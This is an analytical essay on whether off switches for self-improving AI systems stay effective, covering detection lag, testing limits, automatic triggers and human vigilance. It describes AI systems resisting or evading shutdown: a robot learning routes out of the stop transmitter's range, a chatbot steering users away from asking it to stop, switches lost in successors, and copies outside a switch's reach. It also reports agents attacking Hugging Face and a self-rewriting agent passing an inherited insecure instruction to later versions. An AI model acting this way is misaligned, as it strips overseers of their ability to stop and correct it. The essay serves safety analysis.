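# Off switches for AI systems that improve themselves: why they may stop working and which safeguards could last

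## What an off switch needs, and what self-improvement changes

An off switch for an AI system is any means by which people can stop it, from a software command to cutting the power to the building. An ordinary program does nothing to its off switch, and the same engineers write its next version. Recursive self-improvement would change both of these facts. In this process, AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones, with little or no human work.

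Engineers design an off switch around the abilities they expect a system to have, such as how fast it can run, which machines it can reach and what it can alter. A system that is better than those engineers at AI research may gain abilities they did not foresee, or build them into its successors. Nobody has yet observed full recursive self-improvement, and in 2026 AI companies still need people to do much of the work. Predictions about whether today's switches would still work after such self-improvement therefore rest mostly on argument, with some evidence from smaller systems.

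### Five conditions

An off switch works only if five conditions hold. People must notice the trouble in time and judge correctly that it calls for a stop. The system must not resist when they try to stop it. The switch must remain intact in the system's successors, meaning the later systems that it builds, trains or becomes by modifying itself. The switch must also reach every running copy.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a good example of noticing too late in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His switch would have stopped the machines at once, there was only one factory, and he would have known what to do if he had looked in the warehouse.

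People can misjudge a change even when they can see all of it. Suppose a research system submits a change to the code that will train the next model. An engineer reads it the same morning and approves it because she thinks it is just a speed-up, but it also deletes a safety check. She has an off switch and enough time to use it, but she sees no reason to.

A system can learn to resist its off switch without malice or self-awareness. Suppose a warehouse robot earns points in training for every crate it moves and loses points each time an operator stops it by remote control. Over many runs, it settles on routes that keep it out of the transmitter's range. The operator can then see that the robot is about to hit a glass partition, but the stop button doesn't work because the robot is out of range.

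A switch can also be lost between versions. Suppose a company asks a coding system to rewrite its own control program so that it runs faster. The new version passes every test but lacks the routine that checked for the stop command, because none of the tests used that routine. The last problem is copies. An operator may shut down a program on the company's servers while a backup in another data centre carries on with the same task. In Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, Turing's nephew argued that pulling the plug will not work on anything able to spread itself over the internet, and that such a system has escaped "in the instant that it is invented". That goes too far for today's largest models, which need racks of specialised chips to run, but a switch that covers one building will not stop a copy running in another.

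Because all five conditions have to hold, small doubts about each add up. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the switch would work about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). These numbers are only an illustration, and independence is doubtful because one jump in ability could break several conditions at once. If the conditions always failed together, the switch would work 90% of the time, but people would have estimated that figure on systems from before the jump, so it may not hold afterward.

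### What recursive self-improvement is, and which system there is to stop

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, explained recursive self-improvement in lay terms in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (October 2026). A recursive procedure takes its own output as its next input. To list your ancestors, for example, you ask who your parents are, then ask the same question about them, and so on. In recursive self-improvement, people ask an AI system to create a better one, then ask the new system to do the same. Zittrain added that somebody has to decide what counts as "better", and people may also ask each new system to refine that definition. Systems a few generations later could therefore differ a great deal from the first, which matters for control.

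A more exact definition comes from Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. They split a learning system into three layers. The policy *h* is what the system does when it works on a task. The inductive bias *B* is the set of choices that govern how it learns, such as which data it trains on and what objective it optimises. The update function *U* is the procedure that revises those choices. One cycle of improvement, numbered *t*, then looks like this, with *A* for the learning process, *E* for new experience and *F* for feedback on how earlier attempts went:

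hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ, hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

The first line describes ordinary learning. In the second line, *U* appears on both sides because the procedure for making improvements produces its own replacement, which the next cycle uses.

Pu and colleagues illustrate the layers with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent might add an instruction to its own prompt to run tests first, which changes only *h*. It might change the rule that selects its training examples so that later versions see more corrected mistakes, which changes *B*. Or it might replace its procedure for coming up with such rules, for example by searching over several candidates instead of making a single adjustment. Only this last change counts as recursive self-improvement under their definition, and only if the new procedure is kept and reused. Their definition differs slightly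 from the usual one because it depends on what changes, even if people still approve each step, while most writers go by how much of the work people still do.

The word "system" also hides a good deal of variety, and what an operator would have to stop depends on the arrangement.

Most self-improvement today is AI-assisted research. People choose the questions and direct the work, and AI systems speed it up by writing code and running experiments. The system an off switch would stop is a tool that people are using. Closing it slows the team somewhat, and no new model appears unless people keep building one.

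A laboratory could hand most of that process to AI systems. One model could propose experiments, another write the code and a third grade the results, while a scheduler assigns chips to training runs. The result is a new model that takes over some of these jobs, so the laboratory as a whole improves itself even though no single component does. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this idea central to his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that runaway improvement could come from automating research and development across many specialised services, without any one agent that rewrites its own code. Drexler found this fairly reassuring, since people can direct such services and decide what to build with them. An operator has many places to intervene in such a process, but shutting down one model achieves little if the scheduler replaces it. The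 operator has to stop the whole process, including the job queue, the training runs and the half-trained successor stored on disk.

Older theory and nearly all fiction describe a single system that rewrites itself. The purest example is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that Pu and colleagues discuss. It can rewrite any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful by its current standards. The operator of such a system has only one program to stop, but unless the designers put the stop mechanism outside that program, it can rewrite the code that receives the stop command.

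There are no sharp boundaries between these arrangements, so a company could move gradually from AI-assisted research to a mostly automated laboratory. By then, a switch that covered the tools its engineers used would cover only part of what was running.

### Control from Turing to Bostrom

One of the earliest mentions of an off switch for thinking machines is an aside in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), a talk the BBC broadcast on its Third Programme on 15 May 1951. Turing was explaining why people dislike the idea that a machine might think. He thought that even if humans could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", our species would feel greatly humbled. He did not ask how anyone would pick those moments, which requires people to notice trouble and judge it correctly.

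Earlier in the same talk, Turing gave a reason to think this would be hard. He granted that a machine does only what its orders tell it to do, but said the person who gives the orders need not know what will follow from them, just as someone can plant a seed without understanding germination. He expected machines to surprise their programmers and thought the programmers should be pleased about it.

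Nine years later Wiener argued that timing could be a problem even with machines no cleverer than people. Over a limited range, machines already act much faster than humans, so people may not understand how a machine did its task until long after it has finished, when criticism is of no use. Wiener compared this to a driver who sees a wall and brakes but may still hit it because human reactions are slow. He also gave the example of a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because he gets no information from his body about its position. An operator with a perfect switch but late information about the machine is in much the same state, and "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

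Wiener's one piece of evidence from working machines was that programs that learned to play checkers could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and practice. He took this to show that the programs had escaped the complete control of their makers. This is weak evidence, since a checkers program that plays unexpected moves is still trivial to turn off. The paper's conclusion about purposes is stronger, and it covers the case where an off switch is too slow. Wiener wrote that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

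Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the company's famous checkers program, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. A machine is not a genie and has no will, he wrote, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except in the occasional malfunction. He argued that any "intentions" a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* excerpts the passage. The version in Pessimists Archive, a newsletter sceptical of technological alarms, also includes Samuel's phrase "Wiener to the contrary".

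Samuel was probably right about the machines of his time, and his point bears on resistance, because a program without purposes of its own has no reason to fight its operator. But it doesn't answer the rest of Wiener's argument, since the bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do. Turing had already granted Samuel's premise in 1951 and shown that it offers little reassurance, because people do not foresee all the consequences of their own instructions. The "subsidiary intentions" are a likely source of trouble. If an instruction to move crates leads, through rules written in good faith, to a habit of avoiding the transmitter, the habit is still a problem even though it derives from the programmer.

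Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called the later worries "almost paranoid" and judged that events had shown them to be largely unjustified. He also thought that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. But he granted that computers had gone well beyond what Wiener expected in handling information, and that they worked a million times faster than the brain. Two decades without a catastrophe count against Wiener's tone, and Pessimists Archive draws the same lesson from a longer record of failed prophecies. Those two decades are weaker evidence against the argument about speed, and very weak evidence about self-improvement, because no machine in 1981 was designing its successor.

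That idea comes mainly from the statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that a capable enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought that whether it ended in Utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In a better-known paper, often dated 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would set off the explosion. After the first such machine, people would never have to invent anything again, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep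 it under control".

A writer for Gizmodo noticed that people who quote this sentence nearly always drop the proviso. Good expected the designers to learn how to control the machine by asking it. But they could rely on its answer only if it were already honest and cooperative, and people who could not work out the method themselves may not be able to check it either. The machine would therefore have to be docile before anyone asked, and something other than its own advice would have to make it so. The condition is more striking because Good was not opposed to building such a machine. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

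In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom divided the available methods into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do. Operators confine it, deny it resources or information, or set tripwires that shut it down when they detect something suspicious. Motivation selection shapes what the system is trying to achieve. Turing's plug is a form of capability control, while Good's docility and Wiener's concern for the right purpose are forms of motivation selection. Bostrom regarded capability control as a temporary help at best, because a more capable system will find more of the flaws in whatever confines it.

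Two of the five conditions for an off switch depend heavily on what the system is trying to do, so the switch is not purely a form of capability control. These conditions are that the system doesn't resist being stopped and that the switch remains intact in any successor the system designs. Reaching every copy, by contrast, is largely a matter of engineering. A fairly crude switch will do if the system has no objection to stopping. But if the system has some reason to keep running, as a system with almost any long task might, the switch has to withstand the system's best attempt to get around it.

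### Why nobody can fully test the switch beforehand

Engineers test safety devices that they do not trust. Parachute makers drop dummies, and fuse makers overload circuits. These tests work because engineers can put the device under the load it will face in use and can recover if it fails. Both conditions are in doubt for an off switch on a self-improving system.

Suppose a laboratory stops a model on command a thousand times without a failure. The failure rate for that model under those conditions is then below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This result is weak evidence about a stronger model. The tested model may have stopped because it was disposed to stop or because it lacked the skill to do anything else, and the trials would look the same in both cases. Skill changes from one generation to the next. A disposition to stop might carry over, but retraining could remove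 it too.

The laboratory could learn more about the switch by testing it directly on the stronger model. But if the switch fails, the laboratory will have a running system it cannot stop and may not get a second trial. Putting the model in a sealed enclosure first helps only as far as the enclosure holds, and nobody has tested the enclosure against this model either.

Wiener met the same difficulty in 1960 when he considered machines that would learn to fight a nuclear war. They could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train the machines would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would have changed by then anyway. The programmers would have to use war games instead. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about. Testing an off switch on a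 weaker model is likewise a substitute for the real situation, and may differ from it in ways that matter.

Unlike a single leap in ability, self-improvement can change the procedure by which a system improves, and checks that people made under the old procedure may then no longer apply. Pu and colleagues therefore ask for separate evidence that a given update is sound, that its good properties persist in the successors that inherit it, and that a revised improvement procedure keeps producing sound updates. They found that studies of reused improvement procedures focus more on gains in ability than on whether constraints survive and human intervention still works. Judging whether an off switch will last requires evidence about constraints and intervention, and there is little of it.

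The available evidence gives some cause for worry. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent rewrites both a second agent that does the tasks and its own method of rewriting. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which a careful program would reject. The rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on new, harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. The defect outlasted its cause, and checking only the current training tasks would not have revealed it. It was a security flaw in a coding system, however, and had nothing to do with shutdown as such.

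The number of copies matters as well as the number of generations, because a switch that stops one copy in a laboratory has not been tested on a thousand copies that exchange messages. Zittrain pointed out to the Harvard Gazette that AI systems communicate with one another, and that this appears to have changed how the agents behaved when OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, although their operators had meant to keep the agents isolated. He doubted that a developer could easily test for such effects before release with "a single model in a beaker".

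One reply is to improve the system in small steps. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, people can learn a good deal about the next by testing the current one, and they can repeat the test every time. This is sensible, and engineers extend the limits of aircraft in roughly the same way. But it assumes that ability rises smoothly, that a small rise in general ability brings no sudden gain in the particular skill that defeats the switch, and that people have enough time between generations to run the tests. A laboratory that used its faster systems to shorten the cycle would reduce that time.

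Sceptics, and Zittrain too, raise a different objection: if the danger lies in abilities that nobody can foresee, no evidence could ever count against it, and people should be suspicious of an argument that is right by definition. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know that a stronger system will defeat its off switch. The case against relying on tests makes only the more limited claim that a weaker system's pass doesn't settle whether a stronger one would stop. Evidence could count against that claim. If researchers found that systems across many generations kept stopping on command, even though they demonstrably had the skill to avoid it, tests would become a better guide to how systems behave in use.

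Engineers can already test some parts of an off switch with ordinary methods. They can cut the power to a data centre and see what keeps running, count the copies of a model and try to stop them all, or stage a false alarm at three in the morning and time how long the staff take to act.

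## Whether people can respond in time

Response lag is the time from the start of a problem until people have stopped the system. It has three parts: detecting the problem, deciding to stop the system, and stopping it. A staged alarm at three in the morning measures only the last two, because in a real incident people first have to find out that something is wrong.

Suppose a research agent starts copying files to an outside server, and the monitoring team notices eight days later. Managers take another 23 hours to rule out a legitimate backup and accept the loss of an expensive training run. An engineer then needs an hour to end the job on every machine, so the copying stops nine days after it began. Monitoring that caught the copying within an hour would cut that delay to about 25 hours. A stop button that worked in a second instead of an hour, which is what people usually picture as an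 off switch, would shorten it by less than half a percent.

Two incidents from 2026 show how long detection can take. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. Its agents had also accessed a Medicare system on 18 June, but the company did not notice until August, at least 44 days later. These systems were not improving themselves, so the incidents are evidence about how quickly people notice a problem, not about runaway improvement. Both cases also went badly, and the usual detection time may be much shorter because a company that catches a stray agent within minutes has little to announce.

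### Growth during the lag

A slow response gives any system more time to do damage. With self-improvement there is a further cost, because the system that people finally stop may be more capable than the one that caused the problem. If capability doubles every *T* days and the lag is *L* days, it grows by this factor before the stop:

growth = 2^(L/T)

The table applies the formula to a lag of nine days. Its last column gives the longest lag that keeps growth below 10%.

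| Capability doubles every | Growth in nine days | Longest lag for growth under 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.05 times | 16.5 days |
| 30 days | 1.23 times | 4.1 days |
| 7 days | 2.4 times | 23 hours |
| 1 day | 512 times | 3.3 hours |

At the slowest of these rates, capability grows very little in the nine days a company might take to react. If capability doubles every week, the company would have to react within about 13 hours to keep the growth that small. Over the 44-day lag of the Medicare case, capability would multiply by about 1.3 at a doubling time of 120 days, 2.8 at 30 days and 78 at seven days.

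"Capability" here means whatever index is doubling, and a 512-fold rise on one index can be a much smaller rise on another. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point with chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player who is twice as strong as an opponent has odds of two to one. Each doubling of strength adds about 120 rating points, so nine doublings add about 1,080 points, roughly the distance from a good club player to a strong grandmaster. The same improvement is a 512-fold rise on the basic measure and a rise of about two-thirds in rating. An operator could not work out from either number how much harder the player would be to stop.

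A model that is already running also doesn't usually become more capable from one day to the next. Capability grows as newer models replace older ones, so the formula describes how much more capable the laboratory's best system has become by the time of the stop. This growth hardly matters if the problem lies in one old model that nobody has used to build anything. But if that model has been writing the training code for its successors, the operator has to stop systems that are stronger than the one that set off the alarm, and may have to find out which of them inherited the fault.

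### When generations become shorter than the lag

The formula does not determine how small *T* could get. In some models of recursive self-improvement, capability approaches a vertical asymptote, meaning that it passes every finite level before some fixed date. No human response would be fast enough near that date. Ord's paper is about the conditions needed for such an asymptote.

Economists often start from an equation in which the rate of improvement depends on the current level of capability, *A*:

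dA/dt = kAʳ

When *r* equals 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is greater than 1, capability approaches infinity in a finite time. For example, if *r* = 2, *k* = 1 and *A* starts at 1, capability after *t* years is 1/(1 − *t*). It reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months and 100 a few days before the end of the year, when it no longer has a finite value.

Ord objects that this equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas someone has to design, train and deploy each new AI system before it can help with the next. If the same rule is applied in steps, so that each generation adds the square of the current level, capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. At one year per generation, that takes four years. This growth is extraordinarily fast, but as long as the generation time is fixed, capability stays finite and never reaches an asymptote, however much each step adds.

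Ord proves that an asymptote appears if and only if two conditions hold. First, the generation times *Tₙ* must fall towards zero quickly enough that their sum is finite, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Second, capability must grow without limit over those generations. The gain per generation can be small, and can even shrink, as long as the gains add up to infinity.

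Suppose the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The first six then take 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and 0.1875 months, so the sixth takes about six days. Even an infinite series of these generations would take only 12 months in total. The first two take up nine of those months, and during that time people have plenty of time to examine each new system.

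In this example, if people take nine days to respond to a problem that starts early in the first generation, they can still stop the system long before the second begins. With the same lag, if a problem starts at the beginning of the sixth generation, two more generations will be complete and a third under way by the time they act. If it starts at the beginning of the seventh, the series will end before they act. A laboratory that judged its procedures by the first nine months would think them more than adequate.

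For an off switch, though, whether people can respond within a generation matters more than whether there is an asymptote. Suppose instead that the generations take 6 months, then 6/2, 6/3, 6/4 and so on. These times fall too slowly to add up to a finite total, so by Ord's theorem there can be no asymptote. But the 21st generation still takes less than nine days, and it begins after about 21 and a half months. In under two years, people would lose the ability to respond within a generation.

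Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. The feedback loops in AI development differ enormously in length. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, while designing a better way to train a model takes months. An agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, in seconds. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so their gains probably run out unless the slow loops also advance. He expects each loop to have a minimum time that no amount of intelligence can remove. Growth might then speed up for a while, settle into very fast exponential growth at machine speed, and later level off.

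That is a good argument against an asymptote, but it gives limited reassurance about response lag, because the effect of a lag depends on the minimum time per generation. A nine-day lag takes up 15% of a generation if the minimum is two months, but four generations pass during the lag if the minimum is two days. Nobody knows the minimum for a fully automated laboratory. Ord also points out that a steady speed-up could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve doesn't change. If AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress at the human pace would take a year, and as much progress would happen during a nine-day lag as during a 90-day lag without the speed-up.

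Doubling time, the more familiar measure, can hide differences in generation time. One laboratory might double its systems' capability every 30 days, while another makes a 16-fold improvement every 120 days. Both have an average doubling time of 30 days. In the first laboratory, a new generation has a 30% chance of arriving during a nine-day lag, and it would be twice as capable. In the second, the chance is only 7.5%, but the new generation would be 16 times as capable. The second laboratory's staff would usually have time to respond, but when they did not, they would face a system far beyond their ability to handle.

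Ord therefore suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. He also warns against reading too much into a few data points. A process that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after can continue that pattern forever without reaching an asymptote, though it may look as if it is approaching one. Without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, measurements over a limited period cannot show whether an explosion is under way.

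### How fast AI research is speeding up

The most detailed outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks working with internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and published its findings on 5 November. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

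The main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in nine days as it used to make in about 17. That is a real loss of time, but a company could make up for it by reacting twice as fast, which should be possible for most companies.

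The dates of Anthropic's unreleased models give a rough idea of how quickly new generations follow one another. According to The Indian Express, METR's report covers three recent models, whose training runs finished in July, in August to September and in September to October. A new model therefore arrived every month or two. This interval only approximates generation time in Ord's sense, because training runs can overlap and a later model may be based only slightly on the one before it. Still, it was several times as long as the nine days OpenAI needed in July.

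CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though METR called the figure uncertain. If the 80% applies to the increase in speed, AI alone raised the pace of improvement to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, so it was measuring AI-assisted research. People at Anthropic still chose the direction and did the most important work, which put them in a position to notice trouble.

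Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls, putting their productivity with the newest internal model at up to 12 times what it would be without AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same factor. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

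Outsiders cannot easily check METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and that competitors could use them to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

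McCandlish's reason is serious, since publishing a method for accelerating AI development would shorten everyone's generation time. But the redactions mean readers have to rely on METR's judgement about the evidence that matters most here. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. These would help show whether the speed-up is likely to continue.

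The published estimate of 1.9 is also uncertain. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and came to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The figure for the whole industry is lower perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or perhaps because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

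Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document published with the model, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher partly because METR included newer, unreleased models. The gap may also mean that outsiders see the acceleration late, because the company has its newest systems for some time before anyone else can test them.

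Faster progress also doesn't prove that AI systems are driving their own improvement. In April, before METR's assessment, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such a technique can raise the pace without each generation of AI speeding up work on the next. METR likewise thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

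Cunningham and colleagues went further in September 2026 and argued that the feedback loops in AI research are too weak to sustain themselves, meaning that each gain leads to a smaller gain in the next round. If an improvement speeds up research by one unit and each later round adds 0.6 times as much as the one before, the total approaches 2.5 units. If each round added 0.95 times as much, the total would approach 20, and at 1 or more it would grow without limit. A small error in measuring this ratio can therefore turn a modest prediction into an extreme one. METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't show whether the loop is weak or strong, because a weak loop close to its limit and a strong loop that has just started could both produce it.

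*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) also provides some direct evidence of what AI systems cannot yet do. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and Anthropic has since built stronger models. But the result fits METR's finding that AI contributes mainly as an assistant. If people still have to judge what is worth doing, generation time cannot fall much below the time they need to make those judgments.

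METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes AI will soon take over the parts of the work it cannot yet do, but none of the published evidence shows when that will happen.

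The evidence supports a moderate speed-up, probably caused in large part by AI, at a company where people still do the most important work. At that pace, a nine-day lag is bad mainly because of the damage a system can do in that time. The evidence doesn't show generation times falling as Ord's asymptote requires, but companies don't routinely publish those times, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if they started to fall that way.

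### Automatic triggers

If people are too slow, a laboratory could have software end a training run when certain conditions occur, just as a fuse cuts the current without waiting for anyone to detect a fault. Such a trigger can reduce all three parts of the response lag to a fraction of a second.

Financial markets have used triggers like this for years. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share and futures prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At 2:45 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds in the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. No official could have understood the situation and decided to pause trading in time.

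The exchange's engineers could build this safeguard because they knew to look for sudden price movements. They had specified in advance how large a movement should cause a pause, and the exchange's computers measured prices continuously. A separate circuit breaker for the whole share market never fired that afternoon, because its designers had set it for a larger fall in the Dow Jones average than the roughly 9% that occurred. Meanwhile, some individual shares traded at one cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades afterwards, and the following month regulators approved automatic pauses for individual shares.

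An AI laboratory can use the same method for conditions that are easy to count. Its software can stop an agent that contacts an address outside an approved list, starts more copies of itself than its task allows, or uses more processors than its job was given. These precautions are sensible and don't depend on how quickly people react. But they work only for conditions that someone foresaw and can measure, and a system with abilities its designers did not foresee is likely to cause some other kinds of trouble. For example, software can count the lines in a proposed change to the training code, but it is much harder to specify a number that shows whether a change described as a speed-up also weakens a safety check.

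Acceleration itself is hard to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published this view 113 days after that date. It had needed weeks of access to internal data, and its estimates of the speed-up still varied widely with the choice of analysis. An automatic trigger based on how much research has sped up would need a reliable measurement every day, but experts currently cannot agree on the speed-up even in retrospect.

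That judgement can also change quickly. In May, in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was incapable of research and development in key domains. It based this conclusion on evidence that appeared after the report, and said that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. A trigger Anthropic calibrated in the spring would therefore have been based on an assessment that was out of date by the autumn.

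Sensitive triggers also cause false alarms. If a laboratory has 100 training runs going and a trigger fires by mistake in 1% of them each day, it will stop one healthy run a day on average. After a few weeks, the staff will want to raise the threshold or add a way to override the trigger, and either change lets more real problems through. The designers of the Flash Crash safeguard had an easier choice, because a false alarm would delay traders by only five seconds.

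The laboratory can make the automatic response less disruptive by having the trigger pause a run and save its state until somebody has looked at it, instead of ending the run for good. A short pause was enough in the futures market because it gave traders time to come back with new orders. In a laboratory, a pause stops the growth in capability, so investigators no longer have to keep up with a system that is still improving. But they still have to work out what set off the trigger, and they have only as much time as managers allow before the run resumes.

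Triggers also leave the lag unchanged for the problems they miss, which are the ones nobody knew how to specify. Suppose triggers catch 90% of problems within a second and people need nine days for the rest. The average lag falls to less than a day, but if capability doubles every week, systems with the remaining problems still become 2.4 times as capable before anyone stops them.

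## Whether people can judge when to switch the system off

A working off switch helps only if someone uses it when it is needed. When an automatic trigger pauses a training run, for example, a person has to examine the run and decide whether it may continue. If that person wrongly lets it resume, the pause has achieved nothing, even though the system would have stopped permanently if told to.

### What vigilance requires

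Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formally defined this dependence on human judgement. They asked what would guarantee that a system with an off switch does people more good than harm. Their example is a very capable chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping a person talking. The chatbot could disobey a request to stop by opening a new chat window. It could also steer the conversation so that the person never makes the request, in which case making the chatbot obedient would not help.

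In their sense, a person is *vigilant* if she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, stopping is better on average than letting the system carry on. Write *I* for what she knows, *U* for how well things turn out for people, *U₀* for how well they would turn out if the system shut down, and *H* = 0 for a request to shut down. Vigilance then means:

E[U | I] < E[U₀ | I] ⟹ H = 0

A vigilant person may stop the system more often than necessary, but always stops it when necessary. Carey and Everitt also require the system to be obedient, meaning that it always shuts down when someone asks, and cautious, meaning that shutting it down leaves people no worse off, on average, than some neutral level.

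They prove that, on average, an obedient and cautious system that keeps its overseer vigilant benefits people or at least does them no harm. If stopping is better, given what the person knows, she asks the system to stop and it does, so it carries on only when that is at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and the system's caution ensures that always stopping is no worse than neutral.

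Under this definition, vigilance depends on what the person knows, so someone with poor information can be vigilant and still leave a dangerous system running. For example, a laboratory might have 1,000 training runs, of which 20 are dangerous. A sound run gains 1 unit if it continues, a dangerous run loses 20, and a stopped run gains nothing. Reviewers flag 18 of the dangerous runs and, by mistake, 49 of the sound ones. If the flagged runs continued, they would gain 49 units and lose 360, so a vigilant laboratory stops them. It lets the other runs continue because together they gain a net 891 units, even though 2 of them are dangerous.

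Suppose the systems become harder to understand, so the reviewers flag only two of the dangerous runs along with the same 49 sound ones. Letting the flagged runs continue would gain 49 units and lose 40, so a vigilant laboratory would ignore every alarm, and all 20 dangerous runs would continue. The laboratory would still come out 580 units ahead, as the theorem requires.

Stronger systems can also do more damage. If each dangerous run loses 100 units, letting all 1,000 runs continue loses 1,020 units. Stopping only the flagged runs still loses 869, so a vigilant laboratory with these reviewers would have to stop every run. The earlier, better reviewers would have let it keep 933 runs going and gain 731 units. A growing capability gap can thus force a vigilant laboratory to stop many more sound runs, and a laboratory that believes 98% of its runs are sound will find it hard to stop them all.

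Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the requirement is strict. Their guarantee holds only if people are vigilant with probability one, and they expect existing methods to fall short in some cases. The definition also refers to what is truly good for people, which nobody knows how to write down. If designers could write it down, they might make it the system's objective, and shutdown instructions would matter much less.

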